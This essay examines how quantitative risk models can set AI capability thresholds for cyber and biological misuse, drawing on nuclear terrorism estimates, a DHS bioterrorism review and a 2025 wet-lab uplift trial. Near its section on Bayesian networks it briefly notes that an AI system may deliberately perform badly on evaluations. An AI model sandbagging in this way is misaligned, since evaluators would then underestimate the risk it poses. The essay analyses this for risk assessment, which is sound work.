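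A PERT distribution has a maximum, so it excludes the extreme outcomes that can dominate expected harm. However skewed the distribution is, its maximum is at most about 2.2 times its 95th percentile. A lognormal whose 95th percentile is ten times its median exceeds 2.2 times that percentile only 1.3% of the time, but those cases contribute about a fifth of its mean. If the 95th percentile is thirty times the median, the cases above 2.2 times that percentile contribute half the mean.

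The width of a PERT distribution is similarly limited, because its 90% interval can span a factor of at most about 44 from bottom to top. If an expert is unsure by a factor of ten either way, their interval spans a factor of 100, so any PERT fitted to it will be too narrow. The combined distribution can still be wide if the experts disagree. But the fit narrows each expert's widest ranges the most, which should also make the four factors look more equal than they are.

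Murray and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem. Their ranges describe the experts' uncertainty about an average, not the full variation between attacks, and they say this probably underestimates total risk when rare disasters make up much of the harm. They recommend modeling those disasters separately. They think this matters most for damage per attack.

### Two inputs dominate the bioterrorism model

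Righetti names radicalization and epidemic severity as the main sources of uncertainty in his bioterrorism model. He did not calculate each input's share of that uncertainty, but for attacks by science graduates we can easily do so with the square-root rule if we treat his inputs as independent lognormals. The table shows these shares, along with those for the threshold derived in the previous section, which is the permitted rise in laboratory success.

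| Input | Share of uncertainty in yearly deaths | Share of uncertainty in the permitted rise |
|---|---|---|
| Radicalization | 33% | 74% |
| Deaths per epidemic | 33% | Not in the formula |
| Baseline laboratory success | 21% | Not in the formula |
| Operational success | 6% | 13% |
| Actors | 3% | 7% |
| Escalation | 3% | 7% |

The calculation supports his judgement about deaths, since the two inputs he names account for two-thirds of the variance in deaths. But radicalization alone accounts for almost three-quarters of the variance in the threshold. An analyst who wants a better capability threshold should therefore run the sensitivity analysis on the threshold. Analyzing only deaths might lead them to spend half the research budget on the severity of epidemics, which has no effect on a threshold derived from a limit on the probability of epidemics.

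These shares are only as reliable as the ranges used to calculate them. Righetti's range for escalation is narrow, although the experts he surveyed were sharply divided. If that range were as wide as his range for baseline laboratory success, escalation's share of the threshold's uncertainty would rise from 7% to 34%, and radicalization's would fall to 52%.

The contrast with the cyber models may be real. Criminals attack computers every day, so analysts have at least some data on the number of attackers and the damage they do, whereas there is no record of an individual or small group causing an epidemic of the size Righetti models. But Murray and colleagues report deltas rather than shares of log variance, and their distributions cannot represent ranges as wide as some of Righetti's. Both differences would hide a dominant input in the cyber models.

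### Networks that show how inputs depend on each other

The shares in the bioterrorism table assume that the inputs are independent. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, a January 2026 white paper from UC Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity, proposes modeling dependencies with Bayesian networks. In a Bayesian network, each node is a quantity with several possible states, and an arrow from one node to another means that the second quantity's probabilities depend on the first. When an analyst enters new evidence at one node, the software updates the probabilities of the others.

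The white paper uses phishing as an example. Whether an employee opens a malicious email depends partly on how well AI writes and how well the company filters its email, and these two inputs interact strongly. In one experiment the white paper cites, 54% of people clicked on links in phishing emails written by a fully automated AI system, compared with 12% for ordinary phishing. The same study found that an AI model detected 97% of phishing emails with no false alarms. If every company had a filter that good, only about 1.5% of the AI-written emails would both arrive and get a click. The improvement in writing would then matter far less than the share of companies with such a filter. The experiment did not measure that share.

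The white paper suggests a sensitivity analysis that varies the probabilities of root nodes (those with no arrows leading into them) to see which changes most affect the final risk. This could show which AI capability would be most dangerous if it advanced unexpectedly, or which defence would reduce risk most. But if the analyst varies these probabilities one at a time, Saltelli and Annoni's criticism applies here too.

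A node's probabilities must also add up to 100%, so the analyst cannot change one alone. According to *A geometric characterisation of sensitivity analysis in monomial models* (2018), the usual practice is to scale the others in proportion. Suppose the growth in phishing has four possible states with probabilities of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%. Raising the last to 25% lowers the others to about 33%, 25% and 17%, and the measured effect includes all four changes.

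Bayesian networks also allow an analyst to reason from effects to causes. Setting the final node to "intolerable" shows which states of the other nodes probably led to that outcome. This resembles deriving a threshold but does not produce one. A very high capability level might make intolerable risk almost certain and still be an unlikely explanation for it, because few systems have reached that level. To derive a threshold, the analyst has to set the capability node to each level in turn and find where the risk exceeds the limit.

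The white paper doesn't derive a numerical threshold, and its phishing network is only an illustration. It says no standard method exists for turning evaluation results into probabilities. It also presents Bayesian networks as preferable to Monte Carlo simulation, partly because simulation typically requires historical data. This overstates the difference, since Murray and colleagues ran Monte Carlo simulations on simple Bayesian networks using experts' ranges. Both approaches need numerical inputs, and a network with more arrows needs more of them.

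A richer network may help mainly by including uncertainties that the simple product leaves out. The nine cyber models assume that attackers have full access to an AI system's dangerous capabilities, and they do not include defenders' responses. Because these assumptions have no range, sensitivity analysis cannot show that they matter.

The models also treat benchmark scores as accurate. Scores may understate a system's abilities if evaluators don't try hard enough to bring them out or if the system deliberately performs badly. Murray and colleagues point out that this would lower the estimated risk in every scenario. They expect that the probability of such an error, if included in the network, would have more influence than any other input.

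## Whether the result says more than the analysts already believed

Sensitivity analysis identifies the input that matters most, but it relies on the analysts' own estimates. For rare attacks, many of those estimates are opinions, so a critic can object that the derived threshold is just another opinion, stated more precisely. An analyst who thinks epidemic terrorism is very unlikely will choose a low radicalization rate or a low chance of escalation and derive a lax threshold, while a more worried analyst will put higher figures into the same model and derive a strict one. The multiplication is correct in both cases but adds no facts about terrorists.

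### How a model can return almost any answer

The objection is strongest when a model has several uncertain factors, because modest changes to each can produce almost any total. *A Mathematical Model of the Risk of Nuclear Terrorism* (Bunn, 2006) gives a numerical example. In Bunn's example, two terrorist groups each have a 30% chance per year of making a serious attempt to get a nuclear weapon or the material for one, which comes to 0.6 attempts a year. Averaged over four routes (theft by outsiders, theft by insiders, the black market and a gift from a state), an attempt has a 20% chance of obtaining the weapon or material. If it succeeds, the group has a 40% chance of ending up with a working bomb and, if it gets one, a 70% chance of delivering and detonating it. Each attempt therefore has a 5.6% chance of leading to an attack, and the chance of an attack is 3.4% a year, or 29% over ten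 years.

Suppose a reader already believes that the true figure is 1% over ten years, as some analysts did. They can get that result by dividing four of the inputs by 2.4, which lowers attempts to 0.25 a year and the three chances of success to 8%, 17% and 29%. None of these values looks absurd, and the historical record is too thin to rule any of them out. This can happen without cheating, because anyone who rechecks the inputs only when the total looks wrong will drift back to their original estimate.

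Bunn says the 29% matched, by coincidence, the average answer in American senator Richard Lugar's 2005 poll of security experts. A reader who already trusted the poll would have learned nothing about the total from the model.

### Feelings and reference classes

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, make the objection about forecasts of human extinction caused by AI, whose probabilities they call "feelings dressed up as numbers". They say that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic from past frequencies, a reliable theory or personal judgement. Car insurers have past frequencies, and scientists can use physics to extrapolate from thousands of small asteroid impacts to larger ones. Forecasters of extinction by AI have neither past frequencies nor a reliable theory, so they have to rely on judgement.

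Their main evidence is a forecasting tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. The middle half of the AI experts put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 between 0.25% and 12%. The superforecasters' median was 0.38%, and their 25th percentile was too close to zero to read off the graph. The participants spent months trying to persuade each other, with money at stake, but few changed their minds.

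A track record cannot show whom to believe, either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who always know the true probability. The first reports it exactly, but the second never reports less than 1%, and so overstates a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. A judge would need on the order of a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule, and a trillion under another, to be 95% sure of telling from their scores that the first is better.

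Their argument may carry over only partly to capability thresholds. It is aimed at policy that restricts people's freedom, which they think a government must be able to justify to those it affects. They accept that forecasts may help companies make private decisions, so the argument applies more to a regulator's threshold than to a developer's own. Righetti's subject also has more precedent than extinction does, since he could count science graduates and look up the death tolls of natural pandemics.

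He had much less evidence on radicalization, and his estimate depends heavily on which cases he compares it with. His two sets of cases, past attempts to use weapons of this kind and assassination plots, gave rates that differ tenfold. Under the illustrative limit of one extra epidemic per thousand years, graduates' laboratory success could rise by up to 9.6 percentage points at the lower rate and 0.96 at the higher one. Both rates come from real cases, but an analyst still has to decide which cases are relevant.

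### The 2008 review of bioterrorism modeling

In 2006 the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) finished a computer model of bioterrorism risk that ranked 28 biological agents by expected deaths. The model divided an attack into 17 stages, and experts supplied a probability for each possible outcome at each stage. A National Academies committee reviewed the model and in 2008 unanimously recommended that nobody base decisions on it until DHS had corrected its flaws.

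The committee's most basic complaint was that experts had stated in advance how likely terrorists were to choose each target and weapon. It held that such a probability should be "an output of analysis, not an input", because terrorists watch the defences and adapt. *Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk*, a chapter of the National Academies' review, points out that a discovery could completely change how deadly an agent is without changing any of the model's probabilities of attack. An AI risk model with a fixed attempt rate has the same defect, because its number of attempts would stay the same even if AI made attacks far easier.

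Five members of the committee summarised the case for a wider audience in *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008). They objected that parts of the model required data that did not exist for any agent on the list, and that the model's detail created an "illusion regarding the precision of the results". They also argued that experts using this method before September 2001 would have multiplied several small probabilities and dismissed the risk of the attacks as insignificant. That example is weaker, because any exactly specified attack is improbable and the total risk comes from adding up all the possible ones.

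DHS (2008), replying to a draft of the review, said that the experts had taken terrorists' aims and reasoning into account when they gave their probabilities. It also criticised the committee's alternative, in which attackers choose whatever does the most damage, because real terrorists don't know which choices would do that. An analyst would need to model what terrorists *believe* the consequences would be, and the data for that don't exist either.

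DHS has a point, because the committee's approach replaces an opinion about what attackers will do with an opinion about what they want and know. But that approach is better suited to deriving thresholds, since it would at least let the number of attempts change when AI makes success more likely.

### One in eighteen or one in three billion

If models mostly restate beliefs, analysts with different beliefs should get different answers from similar models. Righetti mentions two pairs who did: Bunn and John Mueller on nuclear terrorism, and Ron Fouchier and Lynn Klotz on laboratory accidents. The nuclear case shows most clearly how little beliefs need to differ to produce different answers.

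In *Atomic Obsession*, the political scientist Mueller (2009) argues that the danger of nuclear terrorism is greatly exaggerated. According to a critic's summary published by the Belfer Center, he claims that others have exaggerated what terrorists intend and can do, that the likelihood of their getting a bomb is "vanishingly small", and that the obsession with nuclear weapons has led to harmful policies.

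Mueller's calculation, like Bunn's, multiplies the chances of getting past each obstacle, but it has twenty obstacles where Bunn's has three stages. Michael Levi, another analyst of nuclear terrorism, has used ten obstacles to illustrate a path more favourable to the terrorists.

| | Obstacles | Chance of clearing each | Chance that an attempt succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bunn | 3 | 20%, 40%, 70% | 1 in 18 |
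| Levi's favourable case | 10 | 80% | 1 in 9 |
| Mueller, even odds | 20 | 50% | 1 in a million |
| Mueller, one in three | 20 | 33% | 1 in 3.5 billion |

The top and bottom of the range differ by a factor of hundreds of millions, yet no probability in the table is extreme. Twenty obstacles would give Bunn's result if a group had an 87% chance of clearing each one. The whole dispute could therefore be about whether a typical obstacle stops one group in eight or two in three.

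The number of obstacles matters just as much, and it depends on how the analyst chooses to describe an attack. Dividing the attack into smaller steps should raise the chance of clearing each one. An analyst who splits a stage in two and gives each half the odds of the original makes attacks look rarer without any new evidence. By multiplying the odds, Mueller also treats the obstacles as independent and every failure as final, which pushes the result down. A group that has cleared ten obstacles is probably more competent than average and might get a second try at the eleventh. Bunn warns that differences in the structure of models typically create far more uncertainty than differences in the inputs, and says that he did not try to assess the structural differences.

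*Nuclear terrorism and virtual risk* (Downes and Hobbs, 2017) found published estimates of the yearly probability of nuclear terrorism ranging from one in three billion to more than one in two. (The lower figure is Mueller's, although multiplying the chances of overcoming each obstacle gives a probability per attempt rather than per year.) Downes and Hobbs argue that no one can meaningfully put a number on this risk. With so little data, each analyst's probabilities must be consistent with one another but need not agree with anyone else's.

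Events since 2006 provide little evidence about whether Bunn's or Mueller's figure is more accurate. Bunn's example, with its inputs unchanged, implies about even odds of an attack somewhere in the world within twenty years, and twenty years have passed without one. Someone who thought the two figures equally credible in 2006 should now favour Mueller's by only two to one.

The gap also matters for policy. Bunn puts the cost of an attack at $4 trillion, so his example implies an expected loss of more than $100 billion a year. A 1% probability over ten years would still imply $4 billion a year. Mueller's lowest figure implies about $700 a year at Bunn's rate of attempts.

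### Finding where people disagree

Defenders of quantitative models usually answer that a model shows why two people disagree. SaferAI, the organisation behind the nine cyberattack models, argues that critics can challenge a particular assumption when the chain of numbers is explicit, and the modelers can then improve it. Downes and Hobbs, who reject the totals, would keep the models for this purpose and use the disagreements to choose what to research.

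Bunn's model let at least one reader trace a disagreement to a specific input. A writer at the blog Arms Control Wonk (2007) called the calculation plausible but would have put the probability ten times lower because fissile material is so hard to get. In the model, that means lowering a group's chance of obtaining the material from 20% to about 2%. Bunn and the writer could then argue about the security of nuclear stockpiles rather than the overall risk of nuclear terrorism.

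An explicit calculation also lets readers find mistakes that they couldn't find in a bare assertion. Bunn considers a counterterrorism policy that removes 20% of the groups and cuts the remaining groups' chance of success by 40%, and finds that the ten-year risk falls from 29% to 9.4%. But his calculation starts from a success rate of 3.4% per attempt, while the model's figure is 5.6%. He seems either to have used the yearly probability of an attack by mistake or to have applied the 40% cut twice. With the model's figure, the policy lowers the risk to about 15%, which is about half the original risk rather than a third.

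The bioterrorism review found a similar problem. In the DHS model, a terrorist group that had succeeded once might strike again, and the National Academies committee checked the model's formula for the expected number of attacks. If each further attack has a 90% chance of succeeding, the correct answer is 10, but the formula gives 1.25. A second formula, which DHS's contractor offered later, gives 91. DHS maintained that only one of the alleged errors was real and that it had not affected the results.

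All this applies only if the disagreement is about an input. Mueller and Bunn disagree about how to divide up an attack, and discussing Bunn's three stages would not reveal that. Experts might also agree on every input and still disagree about the total, because some think the model leaves out something important, such as companies improving their defences after heavy losses. A modeler who collects only the inputs will then report a consensus that doesn't exist. Asking experts for the total as well would expose the problem. Righetti asked for both, but the developers of the cyberattack models have not yet had the time or money to compare the two approaches.

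### Consistency and its price

People can also learn something new from a calculation whose inputs are all opinions, because nobody sees all the consequences of what they believe. In Righetti's main scenario, AI raises graduates' laboratory success elevenfold and doubles their willingness to attack. Together, the two changes add nearly twice as many attacks as the sum of what each would add alone. Someone could hold all the beliefs that produce this result without having noticed that it follows from them.

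Consistent beliefs can still be false, and breaking a question into parts can make an answer less accurate. Suppose an expert's direct estimate of yearly harm is uncertain by a factor of 30 either way. Under the square-root rule for combining intervals, the product of three independent inputs, each uncertain by a factor of 10, is uncertain by a factor of 54, which is worse. With three inputs, the product is better only if the expert knows each one to within a factor of about 7. Four independent inputs, each known to within a factor of 3, would give a product uncertain by a factor of 9.

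Experts told the developers of the cyberattack models that narrow questions were easier to think about, which suggests that inputs may often pass this test. An input like radicalization is much less likely to pass, because it is about as poorly understood as the total.

Even a less precise estimate can help if its errors are independent of the errors in the direct guess. The direct guess is uncertain by a factor of 30 and the product by a factor of 54. If their errors were independent, combining them, with more weight on the more precise one, would reduce the uncertainty to a factor of about 13. The objection is strongest here, because if the same gloomy or complacent view lies behind both numbers, they will be wrong in the same direction and combining them will remove little of the error. Combining them helps much only if some inputs come from a source other than the expert's general view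 of the danger, such as a count of graduates or a laboratory trial.

### Rankings that outlive the totals

In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the Reactor Safety Study, which estimated how often American reactors would have severe accidents. Its analysts traced chains of equipment failures and human errors and multiplied the probabilities along each chain. Until then, regulators had worried mostly about the sudden rupture of a large pipe. The study found that small leaks, routine disturbances and operator mistakes contributed more to the risk.

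A review panel under the physicist Harold Lewis reported in 1978 that it could not tell whether the study's accident probabilities were too high or too low, and that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty. The panel still supported the method. In January 1979 the Commission withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary. Two months later, a routine disturbance at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania led to a partial meltdown after a valve stuck open and the operators misread what was happening. The study had drawn attention to this kind of accident. American regulators later adopted numerical safety goals, and they now routinely use the kind of analysis the panel had supported.

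The study's ranking could be right even when its totals were wrong, because an error that affects every chain equally doesn't change their order. The same is true of AI risk models. If one AI system raises graduates' laboratory success by 10 points and another by 5, the first adds twice as much risk through that route, whatever the radicalization rate is, so a developer can compare the two systems without knowing how many terrorists there are.

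DHS offered a similar defence of its bioterrorism model. It had also run a much simpler analysis, which confirmed 75–80% of the model's priorities. This is some reassurance that the complicated mathematics hadn't distorted the ranking, but it is limited because DHS carried out both analyses and could have made the same misjudgements in each.

Deriving a threshold requires the absolute size of the risk, not just a ranking. DHS had divided all its results by an unpublished constant so that the risks of the 28 agents added up to 1. The National Academies committee pointed out that if better detectors and quarantine cut the expected harm from every agent by two-thirds, none of the published results would change. Such figures can't be compared with a limit on deaths per year. When risk is proportional to capability, underestimating the total risk by a factor of ten makes the threshold ten times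 too high, even if the ranking is accurate.

### When the model itself may be wrong

A very low result raises a further difficulty. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2010), in *Probing the Improbable*, examined arguments that some disaster, such as a particle collider destroying the Earth, has a minute probability. Any such argument might contain a mistake, so the probability of the disaster has two parts:

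**P(disaster) = P(disaster if the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if it is flawed) × P(flawed)**

Mueller's figure is 1 in 3.5 billion per attempt. Suppose there is a 1% chance that twenty independent obstacles is the wrong way to describe an attack, and that a better description would give odds of 1 in 1,000. That possibility alone adds 1 in 100,000 to the overall probability, about 35,000 times Mueller's figure, so his figure barely affects the total. Below some level, we learn hardly anything about the risk from a reported probability, because the chance that the model is wrong accounts for nearly all of the risk.

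Larger risk estimates are less sensitive to the chance that the model is flawed. Righetti's baseline is a 0.15% chance of an epidemic per year. If there is a 10% chance that his model is flawed, the risk in that case would have to be about 1.65%, or eleven times his estimate, to double the overall risk. A risk that high is possible, but his own interval extends almost as far.

A developer should therefore be most suspicious of a model that gives a very lax threshold, or none. With a radicalization rate of 1 in a billion, a system that raised graduates' success by 10 points would add only 0.01 percentage points to the yearly risk, a tenth of the illustrative limit. But if the system would add 1 percentage point when the model is wrong, a 9% chance of error is enough to use up the limit.

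The correction also requires numerical estimates. Ord and colleagues looked at how often scientists retract papers as a rough guide to how often arguments fail. AI risk models have no comparable record, and Narayanan and Kapoor point out that no model can calculate the chance that it is wrong. An analyst who follows Ord and colleagues must therefore rely on judgement in the end, and some of the original objection still applies.

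### Four tests

Whether a given model adds anything to its authors' opinions is partly an empirical question. Four tests would help to answer it:

1. Did anyone change their overall estimate after seeing the result?
2. Does replacing the analyst move the threshold more than replacing the evidence?
3. Would the decision be different at the two ends of the range?
4. Did reviewers commit themselves before they saw the author's answer?

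A model could fail one of these tests and still be useful. For instance, if nobody's estimate changed, everyone may have been right to begin with. But a model that fails all four probably records little more than what its authors already thought.

The eleven reviewers gave their first estimates only after reading a draft with Righetti's reasoning. Comparing their final estimates with the model's output could show whether they accepted that output, but not whether it had changed their minds. That would have required an overall estimate from before they read the draft.

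For the same reason, their agreement with Righetti is weak confirmation. Both he and the median reviewer estimated about 2,000 deaths a year at baseline. Such close agreement on so uncertain a quantity would be remarkable if the estimates were independent, but the reviewers had just read the same document, so it might reflect anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has already seen. However, the reviewers were not simply copying, since the experts among them expected AI to add far fewer deaths than Righetti did.

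Using the median superforecaster's radicalization rate instead of Righetti's cuts the permitted rise in laboratory success to about a third. A laboratory trial, the most expensive evidence in the scheme, would show whether an AI system had crossed that threshold, but it would not change the threshold itself, which depends on the number of attackers and their chances of success outside the laboratory. Evidence about both is scarce, so for now a change of analyst probably moves the threshold more than any likely discovery would.

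The model is more useful for making decisions. Righetti's central estimate of the risk added in his main scenario is 1 percentage point a year, and even the bottom of his range reaches the illustrative limit of 0.1 points. The median reviewer's estimates rise by 0.5 points, which is also over the limit. A developer would need stronger safeguards under either estimate, even though one is twice the other. If the limit were 1 point, the answer would depend on whom the developer believed. *Johns Hopkins APL (2024)* reproduces advice from an earlier risk analysis to look for conclusions that don't depend on particular input values. In that analysis, the top of one range of estimates justified five times as much defensive spending as the bottom.

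In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 survey, Williams and colleagues asked 46 experts and 22 superforecasters directly about the total risk. Righetti took some of his inputs from this survey. The median expert estimate for the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a leading team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting.

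These answers closely resemble the results of Righetti's model. The risk rises fivefold in the survey, sevenfold in his model and sixfold in his reviewers' estimates. This could be read as confirming the model, or as showing that its six factors and 100,000 simulations only reproduced what experts say when asked. The comparison doesn't show which reading is right. The survey covers more kinds of attacker and counts only deadlier epidemics, and Righetti co-wrote it, so neither result is an independent check on the other.

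The survey has an advantage in handling evidence because the experts said in advance how much a particular test result would change their estimates. Most of them did not expect AI to achieve that result before 2030, but Williams and colleagues found from test results available in 2025 that a model might already have done so. An expert who stood by their earlier answers would then have had to raise their risk estimate about fivefold, even if their views about terrorists had not changed. If the limit on total risk were 1% a year, that one result would move the median expert's estimate from below the limit to above it.

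It is unclear whether the experts would have raised their estimates, because people can always decide that a test was easier than they had thought or that it measured the wrong thing. Asking the same experts again after the result would show whether it had changed their estimates, and would cost far less than a laboratory trial.

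## What measurement can narrow and what it cannot

The Forecasting Research Institute has since run a similar check with different people and an actual laboratory trial. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists to predict how much AI would help novices with virology work. They also asked how likely people were to cause, by accident or on purpose, an outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion in damage. AI helped much less than most of them had expected. Of the 65 who answered again after learning this, 26 lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

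That change is small compared with the disagreement among forecasters. In the first survey, the middle half of the estimates ran from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200. Laboratory skill can't explain much of this spread, because the people who predicted the trial best gave risk estimates only slightly lower than everyone else's. The estimates moved closer together in the second survey, but by then the forecasters had also seen each other's answers.

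### A trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial, which ran from June to August 2025. In it, 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, had eight weeks in an equipped laboratory. Of these, 77 were randomly assigned to use the internet and the leading AI models of the time, with safety filters off, while the other 76 had only the internet. The main outcome was completing three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

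Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) finished all three core tasks. Because so few finished, Hong and colleagues also pooled the results of all five tasks in the trial, an analysis they had not planned in advance. The estimated uplift on a typical task was 1.4 times, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. For the three core tasks together, it was 1.3 times, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35.

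The thresholds derived earlier ran from 0.32 to 32 percentage points, depending on how many graduates radicalize. The trial's raw counts give a standard 95% interval of about −10 to +7 points for the effect of AI on completing the core tasks. The trial is therefore decent evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not produce the 10-point rise in Righetti's scenario, at least on these tasks. But the interval includes both zero and 3.2 points, so we can't use the trial to distinguish a 3.2-point rise from no rise.

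The pooled estimate seems tighter, but it is a multiple, so the number of percentage points it adds depends on the baseline. At Righetti's baseline of 1%, a 2.35-fold uplift adds about 1.4 points, well under the 3.2-point threshold. At the 6.6% that the internet group achieved, it adds 8.9 points. Neither baseline is clearly right for an attacker. Righetti's figure covers making an influenza-like virus from start to finish, and he estimates that most people give up within a few months. The 6.6% comes from a study in which Hong and colleagues supplied the materials, simplified some steps and paid people to attend.

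### How the threshold sets the size of the trial

The smaller the permitted rise, the more people a trial needs to detect it. Researchers usually accept a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no effect (the significance level) and want an 80% chance of detecting an effect of the size they care about (the power). For success rates p₁ without AI and p₂ with it, the usual approximation is

**people per arm = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²**

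where an arm is one of the two groups and 7.85 comes from the chosen power and significance. For a rise from 1% to 11%, the bracket is 0.0099 + 0.0979 = 0.1078. Dividing by 0.10² and multiplying by 7.85 gives 85 people per arm. The other thresholds need very different numbers:

| Rise from a 1% baseline | People per arm |
|---|---|
| 0.32 points | 17,600 |
| 3.2 points | 385 |
| 10 points (Righetti's scenario) | 85 |
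| 32 points | 18 |

The approximation is rough at the bottom of the table. With 85 people and a 1% success rate, the control arm will probably have one success or none, and a standard correction for such small counts raises the requirement from 85 to a little over 100. Righetti proposed a trial with 100 graduates in total. If they were split evenly between the two arms, the trial would have slightly more than a 50% chance of detecting a 10-point rise.

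If graduates radicalize ten times more often than Righetti thinks, the trial has to be about 46 times larger, which raises its cost. A METR (2026) post on lessons from the completed trial puts that trial's cost at $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant. At that rate, a trial with 17,600 people per arm would cost more than $400 million. METR adds that most of the costs are fixed, so the real figure would be lower, but recruiting 35,000 novices would still be impractical.

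A low success rate also weakens a trial that was planned to be large enough. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, for which about 75 people per arm would have given 90% power. At the rate they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, acknowledges in its summary, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, that one or two lucky participants could swing the main result.

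Researchers need fewer people to detect the same relative uplift if they measure a more common outcome. Detecting a 1.42-fold uplift takes about 1,500 people per arm if 6.6% succeed without AI, but only about 80 if half do. In the cell-growing task, 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. But setting a threshold on overall success requires the overall success rate, and the AI group completed the core tasks no more often than the group without AI.

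Another option is to measure time. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people had eight hours to make a piece of AI training code run faster, some using the model Fable 5 and others the older Opus 4.6. The Fable 5 group matched the Opus 4.6 group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, a speed-up of 1.8. The time-and-persistence model of Clymer and colleagues needs a speed-up as an input, but this one was measured in AI research rather than virology. It also compares two AI models, so an analyst would have to multiply a chain of such comparisons to find the speed-up over working without AI, and the errors would compound.

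### From a test score to a laboratory bench

Most evidence on biological capability comes from written tests, which are much cheaper to repeat than trials. The Virology Capabilities Test covers how to fix experiments that have gone wrong. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that leading experts averaged 22% on parts of it, novices using AI scored 28%, and recent models working alone scored 55–61%. So having novices ask the questions and choose the answers cut the models' score by about half, and the novices would still have to carry out the work.

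Hong and colleagues observed some of this loss. Two-fifths of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine, and people who used AI more did no better at growing cells. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Between the second and the eighth week, the AI group became less convinced that AI was helping them, while the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped.

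*Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025) concludes that a poor score on these tests is a good sign that a model adds little risk, but that a good score is highly ambiguous. Developers could rely on the tests while models were failing them. Now that models beat experts on most of them, developers can't tell from a score whether graduates' success has risen by 1 point or by 30. A harder test may postpone the problem. OpenAI released one in November 2026, and its *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* argues that existing tests may miss the ambiguity of routine laboratory work. The new test still measures how AI agents perform, not how people perform when using them.

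Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* that safety assessments may create a false sense of security when they count on hands-on skills that can't be put into words. They rely partly on conversations in which three 2024 models gave guidance that Brent and McKelvey considered accurate, which is weaker evidence than a trial. The UK government's AI Security Institute has results that are harder to dismiss. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*, non-experts with AI were almost five times as likely to write a feasible protocol for recreating a virus as those with only the internet, and the institute's internal studies found that novices can succeed at hard laboratory tasks. Writing a protocol comes before carrying it out, so the protocol finding and the trial's result could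 both be right.

Unworkable plans also help to explain the trial's result. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, went through the laboratory notebooks and found that only 29 people in the AI group had a plan for the DNA task that could have worked. Of those, 12 (41%) succeeded. Hong and colleagues had recorded 56 people as choosing the right materials, so the low number of successes made a lack of hands-on skill look like the main obstacle. Many of the people without a workable plan had followed bad advice from AI, and Rodriguez and colleagues say that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes. If newer models gave a workable plan to all 60 people who asked for materials, and 41% of them again succeeded, about 25 would finish the task instead of 12. This estimate is probably optimistic, since people who found a good plan despite bad advice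 may also have been better at lab work.

A doubling from better advice alone would matter for any threshold in the table above, but no published trial with 2026 models shows whether it has happened. METR reports that the trial took four people more than a year and that four new frontier models came out during that time. METR proposes running such trials about every six months and using them to check the cheaper tests that developers run on each model in between.

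Even a current trial would only approximate an attack. Like the trial Righetti proposed, it would give people a ready-made laboratory and a deadline, which an attacker would not have. Ho and Berg add that the task may be too simple and that real attackers may be more determined. These biases push in opposite directions and nobody knows how large they are, so an analyst who applies the trial's interval to real attackers is overconfident.

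### Fifty years without an event

Nobody can run a trial to measure how many people attempt epidemic terrorism. The main evidence is that it has not happened. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* makes the broader claim that successful biological attacks are "exceedingly rare". As with nuclear terrorism, a long period without an attack is only weak evidence about how many people attempt one.

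Righetti's 90% interval for the baseline chance of an epidemic runs from 0.02% to 1.4% a year. If the true figure is 0.02%, the chance of fifty years without an epidemic is 0.9998^50, or 99%. If it is 1.4%, the chance is 0.986^50, or 49%. Fifty years without an epidemic would therefore favour the low figure by only two to one. A ratio of twenty to one would require about 215 years without an epidemic.

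Updating a lognormal distribution over Righetti's interval on the fifty-year record lowers the top of the interval from 1.4% to about 0.9%, leaves the bottom unchanged, and reduces the mean by about a third. Even this overstates what the record adds, because Righetti had already used past attacks to estimate radicalization. For much of the period, hardly anyone outside a few specialist laboratories could have made a virus, so those years are weak evidence about a world in which many more people can.

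Failed attempts would be much more informative, because there should be more of them. Righetti's figures imply that science graduates make about 0.6 serious attempts a year, with a tenfold uncertainty in either direction. If a security agency had a complete ten-year record showing six attempts, the 90% interval for the rate would run from about 2.6 to 11.8 attempts per decade. The top of the interval would then be less than five times the bottom, instead of 100 times. But the complete record is missing. Someone who orders a few supplies, gets nowhere and gives up after a month may never be noticed, and agencies that do find such people have reasons not to publish the details.

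### Why cybercrime records help less than they should

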